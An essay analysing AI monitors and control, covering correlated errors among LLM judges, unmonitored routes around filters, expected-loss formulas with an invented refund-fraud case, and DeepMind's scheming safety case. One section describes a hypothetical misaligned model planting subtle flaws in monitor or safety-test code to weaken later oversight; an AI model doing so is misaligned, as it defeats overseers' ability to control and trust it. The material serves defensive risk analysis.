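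Adding a second filter doesn't change what the first one catches, but it can make the people who maintain each filter less careful. If a retailer's engineers know that a moderation service checks every answer, they may put off fixing a gap in their own output filter, while the service's staff assume that the retailer has its own filter. Making one person responsible for testing the whole chain can prevent this, but that person needs access to every part of it.

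Ghaffarzadegan also simulated Sagan's three mechanisms, with managers who hire guards whenever security falls below a target. Of the three, only shared faults were enough on their own to make this policy backfire. The managers could supervise a limited number of guards, so further hiring let in more infiltrators, security fell, and the managers hired again. Shirking alone wasted money without making the site less secure, but it made infiltration worse when the two were combined. The remedy was to increase supervision in step with the number of guards. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but the remedy makes sense for AI oversight too, because each filter a company adds without hiring anyone to check its updates gives attackers another way in.

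### Do protected people take more risks?

Managers overcompensate when they use up the extra safety by running more dangerous operations. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone kept security close to the target, but managers kept opening risky facilities, so any other failure could do more damage.

Traffic researchers call the same idea risk compensation, and the evidence for it is weak for both seat belts and bicycle helmets. Norman (2004) writes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that people drive faster when their cars have seat belts. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, who compared American states in 2003, found that wearing seat belts saved lives, and found no significant sign that it led to more dangerous driving. Of 23 studies in a systematic review of bicycle helmets, 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed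 results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) also argue in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that one of the few experiments on the question reached a false conclusion, and that other writers often cite it as proof.

Anti-lock brakes are a better example of people taking more risks when they have more protection. In the 1980s, researchers followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with anti-lock brakes and some without. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents, and observers who rode along found that their drivers drove less carefully. One plausible explanation for the difference between brakes and helmets is that good brakes let a taxi driver drive faster and brake later, whereas a helmet offers a cyclist no such advantage.

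If that is right, companies have good reason to worry about their managers, because a monitor often lets a company save money or serve more customers. Suppose the retailer's agent can refund up to 30 euros and receives 100 false claims for the full amount, which would cost 3,000 euros. A filter that catches 90 of them reduces the loss to 300 euros. If a manager then raises the limit to 300 euros and the fraudsters claim the new maximum, the 10 claims that the filter misses cost 3,000 euros.

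Raising the limit may still be a good decision, since honest customers with larger claims no longer have to wait. But the manager's confidence is false assurance if the filter catches fewer claims than expected. If it catches only 70 of the 100 claims, the loss rises to 9,000 euros, three times what it was before there was a filter. The retailer can guard against this by requiring a recent test of the filter before anyone raises the limit, though testing delays a change that customers may want. The behavior of taxi drivers is only a rough guide to that of managers, who have more time to think and usually don't bear the losses themselves.

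### Requests that never reach the monitor

Norman adds to Sagan's account that when a safety measure gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated employees are the ones who get around it. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. With AI, if a monitor keeps blocking an employee's legitimate question, the employee can paste it into a personal account on a phone. The company may then record fewer violations even though the confidential text is going somewhere it can't see.

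Gaps like this make a monitor's published accuracy misleading. If 80 per cent of attacks reach a filter and it catches 99 per cent of those, it stops about 79 per cent overall. An attacker who knows the unmonitored route can use it every time, and the filter then stops none of their attacks. The gap may be a personal phone, a photo that the filter doesn't scan, or a second way of reaching the same model.

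A dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026 concerned the last of these. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) described the company's work to help Claude answer questions about the elections, including when, where and how to vote. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of all answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's.

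Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

If Anthropic is right, a company that builds a voter information service on the developer interface could wrongly assume that it has the same safeguards as Claude's website. Comparable results on the website, as described in the nonprofit's reply, would instead suggest that the safeguards did little for these questions even when they were on. Both could be partly true. Asking the same questions on both interfaces on the same day, with the safeguards on and then off, would largely settle the matter, but only Anthropic could run the whole test. These safeguards were meant to improve answers rather than catch attackers, so the case is evidence of confusion about where safeguards apply more than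 of a failed monitor.

A company can look for such gaps by listing every route to its models and regularly sending a harmless test request that the monitor should block along each one. For the retailer, the routes would include email, the website chat, uploaded photos, the mobile app and the engineers' test accounts. Testing known routes takes little work, but it can't detect employees using unapproved systems on their own phones. Making the approved system pleasant to use, with a quick way to appeal wrongful blocks, would probably reduce that use more than adding another filter.

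Companies also need to know what they want the monitor to catch. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating the misuse of advanced AI are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a 99 per cent catch rate applies only to the attacks the testers thought to include.

Human review can give the same false impression of coverage. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer with 10,000 alarms and no authority to stop the refund agent is in that position. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, closing every alarm within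 a day is little evidence that the reviewers reduce harm, and the retailer would have to compare its fraud losses with and without them.

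## Monitors that share the faults of the system they watch

Two safeguards may miss the same cases, so together they can protect much less than their separate scores suggest, even when nobody relies on them too heavily. Suppose an American receipt gives the date as 04/11, meaning 11 April. The retailer's refund agent reads it as 4 November and pays out on an expired guarantee. A monitor that runs on the same model may well misread the date the same way and approve the payment. Shared faults were one of Sagan's objections to extra guards, and researchers have measured them in language models.

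### What two filters miss together

Suppose each of two filters misses 10 per cent of false refund claims. If they fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 per cent, of these claims. If some of their misses have the same cause, the figure is higher.

Safety engineers call the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason a common-cause failure. A risk handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to allow for it, the beta-factor model. The model divides each component's failures into a share β, whose cause disables all the similar components together, and a remainder that strikes each one separately. If each filter misses a share Q of false claims, the share that both miss is:

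βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is 10 per cent and β is 30 per cent, the shared part is 3 per cent and the chance overlap of the rest is 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 per cent. About 3.5 per cent of false claims therefore get past both filters. That is 35 in every 1,000, instead of the 10 that a manager would expect from multiplying the scores.

A third filter of the same kind would reduce this only to 3.0 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if the filters failed independently. The model somewhat overestimates the risk because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed method in which some components can survive, but its handbook still describes the simple version as useful when data are scarce.

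Improving the filters can help more than making them less alike. Halving both miss rates lowers the joint miss rate to 1.6 per cent, while halving the shared part lowers it only to 2.2 per cent.

These figures are averages over ordinary claims, so they don't apply to a fraudster who knows the gaps. A monitoring model may also be unreliable or manipulated.

### How alike are the mistakes?

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so counting agreements reveals little about shared faults. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. For each multiple-choice question, they take the probability that each model gives to each option and calculate how likely the two models are to choose the same one. They then compare the average with the agreement they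 would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would, by chance, both be right on 64 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent. If they agree on 75 per cent, κ is about 0.28. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

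Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

The team also asked nine models to judge whether answers from 39 others were correct, without access to the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. A monitor with the same bias would be most lenient towards agents whose faults it shares.

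Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

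More accurate models again made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the developer mattered more.

The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong options are tempting and people choose them too. This matters for explaining why models agree, but much less to a company whose two filters both approve a false claim. A more serious limitation is that neither measure shows how often both models are wrong, which such a company needs to know.

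### Panels of judges in 2026

Several newer studies tested whether models used as judges, a job close to a monitor's, go wrong on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers. Three frontier models (the most capable of their time) from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one dataset. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together. The correlation between a frontier model and a small, freely downloadable one was only 0.07.

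Part of the 0.56 correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because wherever the key is wrong, every good judge appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 per cent of the key hardly changed the correlation, but they reported this for their ten smaller judges, which made so many real errors that a few false ones would matter little. A faulty key could matter a good deal for judges that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

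Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independence predicted fewer than one. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so a shared error is sometimes only a shared minority opinion. But shared difficulty could explain only a small part of the correlation.

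In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) come closest to measuring a monitor's misses, because they counted only cases in which models accept a false claim. The correlation between these errors was about 0.25 among 15 open models. They also use a formula to calculate how often two monitors miss the same case. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of cases, both miss (1 + 9ρ) per cent, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

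| Pair of monitors | Correlation measured by | Error correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | – | 0 | 1.0% |
| Frontier model and small open model | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two open models | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| The filters in the example above | – | 0.28 | 3.5% |
| Two of nine judges | Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two frontier models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% |

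The assumption that 30 per cent of misses have a shared cause is therefore realistic, though the true figure may be higher for two frontier models. But none of these studies involved fraud, and the figure for a retailer's own filters could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

Correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat each of its members. Kohli's panel, however, did no better than its best judge. A company that has one very good monitor may gain little by letting weaker ones outvote it.

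### AI systems that help build their own oversight

Shared faults can also enter when people build the oversight layer. AI systems now help write and review code for monitors, logs and safety tests, so a model's blind spot can end up in the tools that later oversee it or its successors.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this circle. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and a good understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and its tests suggested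 that Gemini did not have both.

The six reviewers describe how harm could arise over several generations of models. Today's model helps write the code for a monitor, an access control or a safety test, and the code contains a small flaw. The code works in ordinary use, and engineers who trust the model's earlier work approve it. Months or years later, the company uses the flawed tool to test or supervise a more capable model. By then the flaw is hard to find, particularly if it is a gap in the logs investigators would normally check.

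In one version of this scenario, a misaligned model (one with goals of its own) plants the flaw deliberately. The reviewers consider the plausibility of this low to moderate, but rising. In another version, the model has no bad intentions, but engineers hand over more and more of the work until nobody understands the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The reviewers find this highly plausible unless a company has robust oversight. Both versions are hypothetical, and the reviewers had only limited contact with DeepMind, so they had to reconstruct much of how the company uses its models.

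DeepMind's claim was narrower than a summary might suggest. Its case covered immediate successors for only about four months, and DeepMind listed weaknesses in the argument. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and commended the company for publishing its tests, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released the model or meant it as research.

DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. Human engineers also write controls that later apply to themselves, and companies manage this by having a colleague check the work. The comparison is weaker if the colleague is another copy of the same model, because the copies may all have the same blind spot, which is unlikely among many human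 engineers.

DeepMind has since stopped relying only on the limits of its models' abilities. In its AI Control Roadmap of June 2026, the company assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and try to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the company had already run a prototype monitor on about a million coding tasks and sent suspicious findings to people. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* adds that its researchers have built monitoring into agents the company uses internally and are working to improve its coverage.

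That prototype was a passive monitor, which is less of a drawback here than with refunds because there is time to find a flaw that does no harm for months. Whether the monitor shares the faults of the system it watches depends on which model it uses and who checks its code.

### A second model from another family

A common remedy is to choose a monitor from a different model family, meaning a different group of related models from one developer. This makes errors less correlated, with a correlation in *SynthAVE* of 0.34 across families and 0.53 within them. But Gorbett and colleagues found that it hardly reduced joint misses when they tested probes, small programs that judge a claim by reading a model's internal state. Choosing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both probes accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of probe, but raised it from 8.4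 to 8.9 per cent with another.

The formula helps explain this, because correlation accounted for only about half of the joint misses and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Switching to a less similar monitor can leave a company no better off if that monitor is also less accurate. Individual pairs varied far more than families did, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the developer's name is a poor basis for choosing a monitor.

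Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to select models without an answer key. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shrink each pair of models' responses together. Responses with similar structure shrink more. In majority votes, groups of five models that were least alike by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, a modest gain from a measurement that takes little compute.

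Mixing large and small models may also make a panel's judges more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those three.

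The retailer can measure the overlap by sending 200 invented frauds through both filters. If each filter misses 10 per cent independently, about two frauds should get past both. If seven do, that matches the 3.5 per cent in the example. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 7 per cent, but that whole range is above the 1 per cent expected from independent filters, so the result would show that the filters aren't independent.

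### Rules that don't read the email

Even a different kind of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a separate class of models, for grading work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, possibly because all the judges read the criteria too literally or because the criteria were incomplete.

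A simple rule can fail for reasons unrelated to a language model's failures because it uses different information. For example, the retailer's payment system can refuse any refund larger than the price of the order. The rule never reads the customer's email, so a persuasive story can't affect it. Suppose the first filter misses 10 per cent of false claims and a set of rules misses 35 per cent, independently. Together they miss 3.5 per cent, about the same as two language models that each miss 10 per cent and share 30 per cent of their misses. Adding a crude check can therefore help about as much as adding a much more accurate language model.

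But rules catch only what somebody can specify in advance. They can't detect a false story about a kettle that really cost 30 euros. They can also share a fault with the model if the same misunderstanding shaped both, as could happen if an engineer asked the refund agent's model to write the rule for reading dates.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest another simple check that looks for contradictions. A program gives two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it. After the team corrected for the models' general tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't detect the rest, because two models that consistently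 give the same wrong answer look the same as two models that are right. It also doubles the number of questions the retailer has to pay for.

### Separate suppliers and builders

Buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee two different designs, a point the NRC's handbook makes about machinery. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

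Even different designs can share a part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps. Plants install both types so that one still works if the other loses its source of power, but this did not protect against a fault in the packing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives separate guidance on hidden design faults in digital control systems.

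The handbook lists four shared factors that tend to make components fail together: operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. A retailer can similarly check whether its filters receive the same shortened version of an email, run in the same data centre, use the same underlying model or get updates from the same engineer. For example, two moderation services that depend on Cloudflare could have gone down together in its November 2025 outage.

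A company can break the circularity in the DeepMind review by separating the people and models that build a monitor from those that test it. One model could write the code and another the tests, while a person reads the few parts that decide what the monitor blocks and records. This works best if those parts are short. It can't remove the problem completely, because someone also has to check the tests, and engineers who read less code each year get worse at finding faults in it.

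Each of these remedies also enlarges the attack surface by adding a second provider or data centre. Less similar filters also block more honest customers, because their errors overlap less. Suppose each of two filters wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, and either can stop a request. Together they block about 2 per cent if their errors are independent, but about 1.7 per cent if 30 per cent of the errors have a shared cause. A simple rule inside the retailer's own payment system avoids most of this added risk of attack, since it sends no text to anyone and needs no outside key.

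## Adding up the risk, with a worked comparison

To weigh the fraud that a filter stops against the new risks it adds, a company has to measure both in the same unit, usually the expected loss per year in money. Let H be the harm that an AI system would cause in an average year without a monitor. With a monitor, total risk is:

H(1 − d)(1 + k) + bB + oO + F

- d is the share of the harm that the monitor stops.
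- k is the rise in underlying harm because people rely on the monitor too much. A k of 0.3 means 30 per cent more harm for the monitor to catch.
- b is the yearly chance of a breach through the monitor, and B is what a breach costs.
- o is the number of hours a year for which the monitor stops the system, and O is the cost of each hour.
- F is the yearly cost of wrongly blocked requests.

The monitor lowers total risk if this sum is less than H. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) uses a similar method. It compares the expected yearly loss from each risk before and after a company adopts an AI system, then adds up the differences, so new risks offset reductions in existing ones.

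The share d measures how much harm is prevented, not how many alarms are raised. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits d into three steps: detecting a failure, acting in time and containing the damage. If a monitor detects 80 per cent of false refunds, staff act in time on 90 per cent of those, and they recover the money in five out of six of those cases, d is 60 per cent. If the monitor detects every false refund but alerts nobody, d is zero.

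Multiplying the steps this way works only if the failures the monitor misses are as harmful as those it catches. If the monitor mostly catches small frauds, its catch rate overstates the benefit. Srivastava also assumes that monitoring doesn't change how often the system fails or how badly, and k relaxes that assumption.

### When reliance cancels the benefit

Leave out breaches, outages and wrongful blocks for a moment. The monitor then makes no difference to total risk when (1 − d)(1 + k) = 1, which gives:

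k = d / (1 − d)

The break-even k is 0.25 for a monitor that stops 20 per cent of harm and 9 for one that stops 90 per cent. The retailer's filter caught 90 per cent of false claims, and the manager reached a k of exactly 9 by raising the refund limit tenfold.

Weak monitors are therefore the easiest to turn into a net loss. They leave most of the harm in place, and any extra risk-taking multiplies what is left. The other costs lower the threshold further. If C is the sum bB + oO + F, the break-even becomes:

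k = (d − C/H) / (1 − d)

When these added harms equal 40 per cent of H, a monitor that stops 20 per cent of harm is a net loss even if nobody relies on it. One that stops 90 per cent is still a net benefit when k is 5.

A strong monitor can still be unsafe, because people probably rely more on a monitor that seems to work. But staff rarely know d, only that the company has installed a monitor, so they may rely on a weak one with a good reputation as much as on a strong one.

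### An invented case

Consider an invented company whose AI agent would cause $1 million of harm a year without a monitor. The company buys an inline monitor that stops 60 per cent of the harm, but reliance on the monitor raises the underlying harm by 30 per cent. The monitor has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million breach. Its outages stop the agent for ten hours a year, slightly more than for a component with 99.9 per cent uptime, and each hour costs $15,000. Wrongful blocks cost $50,000 a year.

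The remaining harm is $1,000,000 × 0.4 × 1.3, or $520,000. Breaches add $200,000, outages $150,000 and wrongful blocks $50,000, for a total of $920,000. The monitor stops 60 per cent of the harm but reduces total risk by only $80,000, or 8 per cent.

This gain disappears if k is 0.5 instead of 0.3, if the yearly chance of a breach is 2.8 per cent, if outages last a little over 15 hours, or if the monitor stops 54 per cent of the harm instead of 60. Even if all the figures are right, the gain may not cover the monitor's fees and a reviewer's salary, which the formula leaves out because they are ordinary expenses rather than harm.

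If shorter retention cuts the cost of a breach to $2 million, the gain rises to $240,000. That is more than the company would gain by eliminating outages, and deleting text is usually easier. But $2 million is realistic only for a quick theft, not for a long, unnoticed intrusion.

### Four designs compared

The company could also run the monitor itself, use a passive monitor, or buy two monitors. The figures in the next table are invented too, with H still at $1,000,000 and an outage hour at $15,000.

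| Design | d | k | Yearly chance of a breach | Cost of a breach | Outage hours | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inline monitor, full logs | 0.60 | 0.3 | 2% | $10 million | 10 | $50,000 |
| Self-run inline monitor, full logs | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1% | $10 million | 14 | $50,000 |
| Passive monitor, redacted logs | 0.35 | 0.1 | 2% | $2 million | 0 | $10,000 |
| Two hosted inline monitors, full logs | 0.80 | 0.3 | 4% | $10 million | 20 | $85,000 |

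An organization that runs its own monitor doesn't send the text to an outside supplier, so a breach is less likely. But a small team sees fewer new attacks than a supplier with thousands of customers and takes longer to repair faults.

The passive monitor can't stop a false refund, but staff can still recover some of the money and close the fraudster's account. Managers know it can't block anything, so they rely on it less. With this monitor, the wrongful blocks are accounts that staff suspend by mistake.

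Each of the two hosted monitors misses 40 per cent of the harm. If 30 per cent of these misses have a shared cause, the two together miss about 20 per cent of the harm, according to the common-cause calculation. Both suppliers hold the text, and either monitor can stop the agent.

| Design (thousands of dollars) | Remaining harm | Breaches | Outages | Wrongful blocks | Total risk | Gain | Gain if a breach costs $2 million |
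|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inline | 520 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 920 | 80 | 240 |
| Self-run inline | 585 | 100 | 210 | 50 | 945 | 55 | 135 |
| Passive, redacted | 715 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 765 | 235 | 235 |
| Two hosted inline | 260 | 400 | 300 | 85 | 1,045 | −45 | 275 |

With full logs, the pair of monitors stops the most harm but has the worst total. It has the best total if a breach costs $2 million instead. The company should decide what to store before it decides how many monitors to run, because the storage decision matters more here.

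The difference between hosted and self-run monitoring is too small to favour either, since two fewer outage hours would put the self-run monitor ahead. The passive monitor's lead depends on staff being able to reverse the harm. If they could undo only 10 per cent of it, because the agent leaks secrets or pays into accounts that fraudsters empty within minutes, the passive monitor would increase total risk by $40,000.

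The result for two monitors also depends on a guess about how often both miss the same things. Srivastava advises against assuming that safeguards fail independently unless tests show that they do. Two monitors that each miss 40 per cent could together miss between 0 and 40 per cent, so with full logs the result could range from a gain of $215,000 to a loss of $305,000.

### How good are the data?

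Several studies give figures for d, but the figures vary widely, even for one product. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode. During coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

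In March, Anthropic had reported that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent. The invented company gains $457,000 a year if d is 89 per cent and loses $453,000 if d is 19 per cent, so it has to find out which test is closer to its own traffic.

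The company can run that test itself, but it needs many cases. If a monitor stops 60 of 100 planted attacks of equal size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. In the invented case, the result could then be anything from a loss of $50,000 to a gain of $210,000. The company would need roughly 250 planted attacks to distinguish a monitor that stops 60 per cent from one that only breaks even.

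A second safeguard's own catch rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, though the gain could be larger if people pay more attention when they see fewer requests.

There is hardly any direct evidence on k. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, which is 62 per cent lower. In the experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands and the testers let through 910, so the expected reduction would have been 87 per cent. If reliance explained the whole gap between 62 and 87 per cent, k would be about 2.

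That would be a bold conclusion, because users chose their own mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and real commands are less obviously dangerous than planted ones. Anthropic also reports that its business customers complete about 25 per cent more code changes with auto mode, which gives the agents more chances to go wrong. But the extra work has value, so not all of the increase is misplaced reliance. A company could measure k properly by giving the monitor to randomly chosen teams and comparing what they let their agents do with what the other teams allow.

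Bunn proposed filling the same gap for guards by measuring their performance in mock attacks, which American nuclear plants already hold. Guards in these exercises know a test is under way, so they are unlikely to leave the work to others as they might on an ordinary night. Planted cases that reviewers don't know about should give a more accurate result.

For b, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3 per cent chance of a significant security incident in a year. The figure is 7.3 per cent for retailers and 11.2 per cent for manufacturers. These rates cover incidents of every kind, so they are far too high for the monitor alone, though they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. The invented 2 per cent amounts to a guess that the monitor adds about a fifth to a typical firm's risk.

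There are more data on B. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million worldwide, and about $6 million when the attackers used AI. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarising the same survey of 602 breached organisations, gives an American average of $11.5 million. The invented company's gain rises to $180,000 with the worldwide figure and falls to $50,000 with the American one.

A firm's size affects its likely losses even more than its country does. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 0.7 per cent of insurance claims from firms with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24 per cent of those from larger firms. A small firm that used the invented $10 million figure would badly overestimate its risk.

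The median loss in the Cyentia Institute's data was almost $3 million, while an extreme one cost $32 million. The formula needs the mean, which a few huge losses can pull far above the median. Studies of companies' costs also tend to leave out customers' losses, which total risk should include.

Outage figures mostly describe data centres. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that outages per site have become less frequent for the fifth year in a row. But 57 per cent of respondents to Uptime's latest annual survey said their most recent major outage had cost over $100,000, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026). ITWeb Africa's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) reports that outside suppliers accounted for about two-thirds of the outages that became public over nine years. A company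 can estimate its o and O better from its own records of past outages and lost sales.

F is the easiest term to measure. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a year would have 4,000 wrongful blocks, so the invented $50,000 works out to $12.50 per block. The cost of an error varies widely between uses. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, prices a missed breakdown at $50,000 and a false alarm at $200 plus downtime. Excluding downtime, a missed breakdown costs as much as 250 false alarms.

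### One supplier, thousands of customers

Suppose 5,000 companies use the same hosted monitor, and each has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $10 million breach. Their combined expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the breaches are independent, about 100 companies suffer one in a typical year, and the number rarely falls below 70 or exceeds 130. If every breach comes from a break-in at the supplier, then on average 49 years out of 50 pass without a breach, and in the other year all 5,000 companies are breached and lose a total of $50 billion. The term bB is $200,000 for each company in both cases.

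The difference matters to an individual company because a shared disaster makes its own breach more expensive. The affected companies all need the same investigators and replacement suppliers in the same week, and insurers, who normally rely on their customers' losses being independent, may not be able to pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI-related threats and found none that covers simultaneous losses across the customers of one model provider. The newest AI insurers have written policies for less than two years, which is too short to learn what such an event would cost.

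Large shared losses have happened outside AI. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) looked at the 50 largest incidents that spread across several organisations. Insiders or outside partners caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99 per cent of the recorded losses. The institute advises companies to consider what access and data each partner holds, as well as its security. A company that ranked its partners by access and data would place a hosted monitor with full logs near the top.

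Srivastava recommends calculating a stressed loss as well as the average loss. The company describes a severe but plausible event, such as a break-in at the supplier during an outage, and asks whether it could survive the loss. It doesn't need to estimate the event's probability. A company with $5 million in reserve can't pay for a $10 million breach, even if the average cost is only $200,000 a year. For such a company, cutting B is worth more than the formula implies.

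### Attackers who adapt

The formula treats d as a fixed property of the monitor, but d falls to zero if fraudsters learn to send only the claims that the hosted monitor misses. Total risk then rises to $1.7 million, because the company still has the extra reliance and all the monitor's costs.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that expected-loss estimates can also lead a defender to protect the wrong target. In its example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

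In the usual analysis, the defender assumes that the attacker will learn nothing more before choosing B, and so protects heavily against B. If the attacker can first find out whether B will work, protecting against both A and B saves more lives, even when the defender's estimates of success are correct. There is a 60 per cent chance that B will work, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise, the attacker tries A. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

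Acting on a risk estimate can also make it wrong. If fraudsters learn that a company has concentrated its checks on large refunds, they will request small ones, and the ranking that justified the checks will no longer be accurate.

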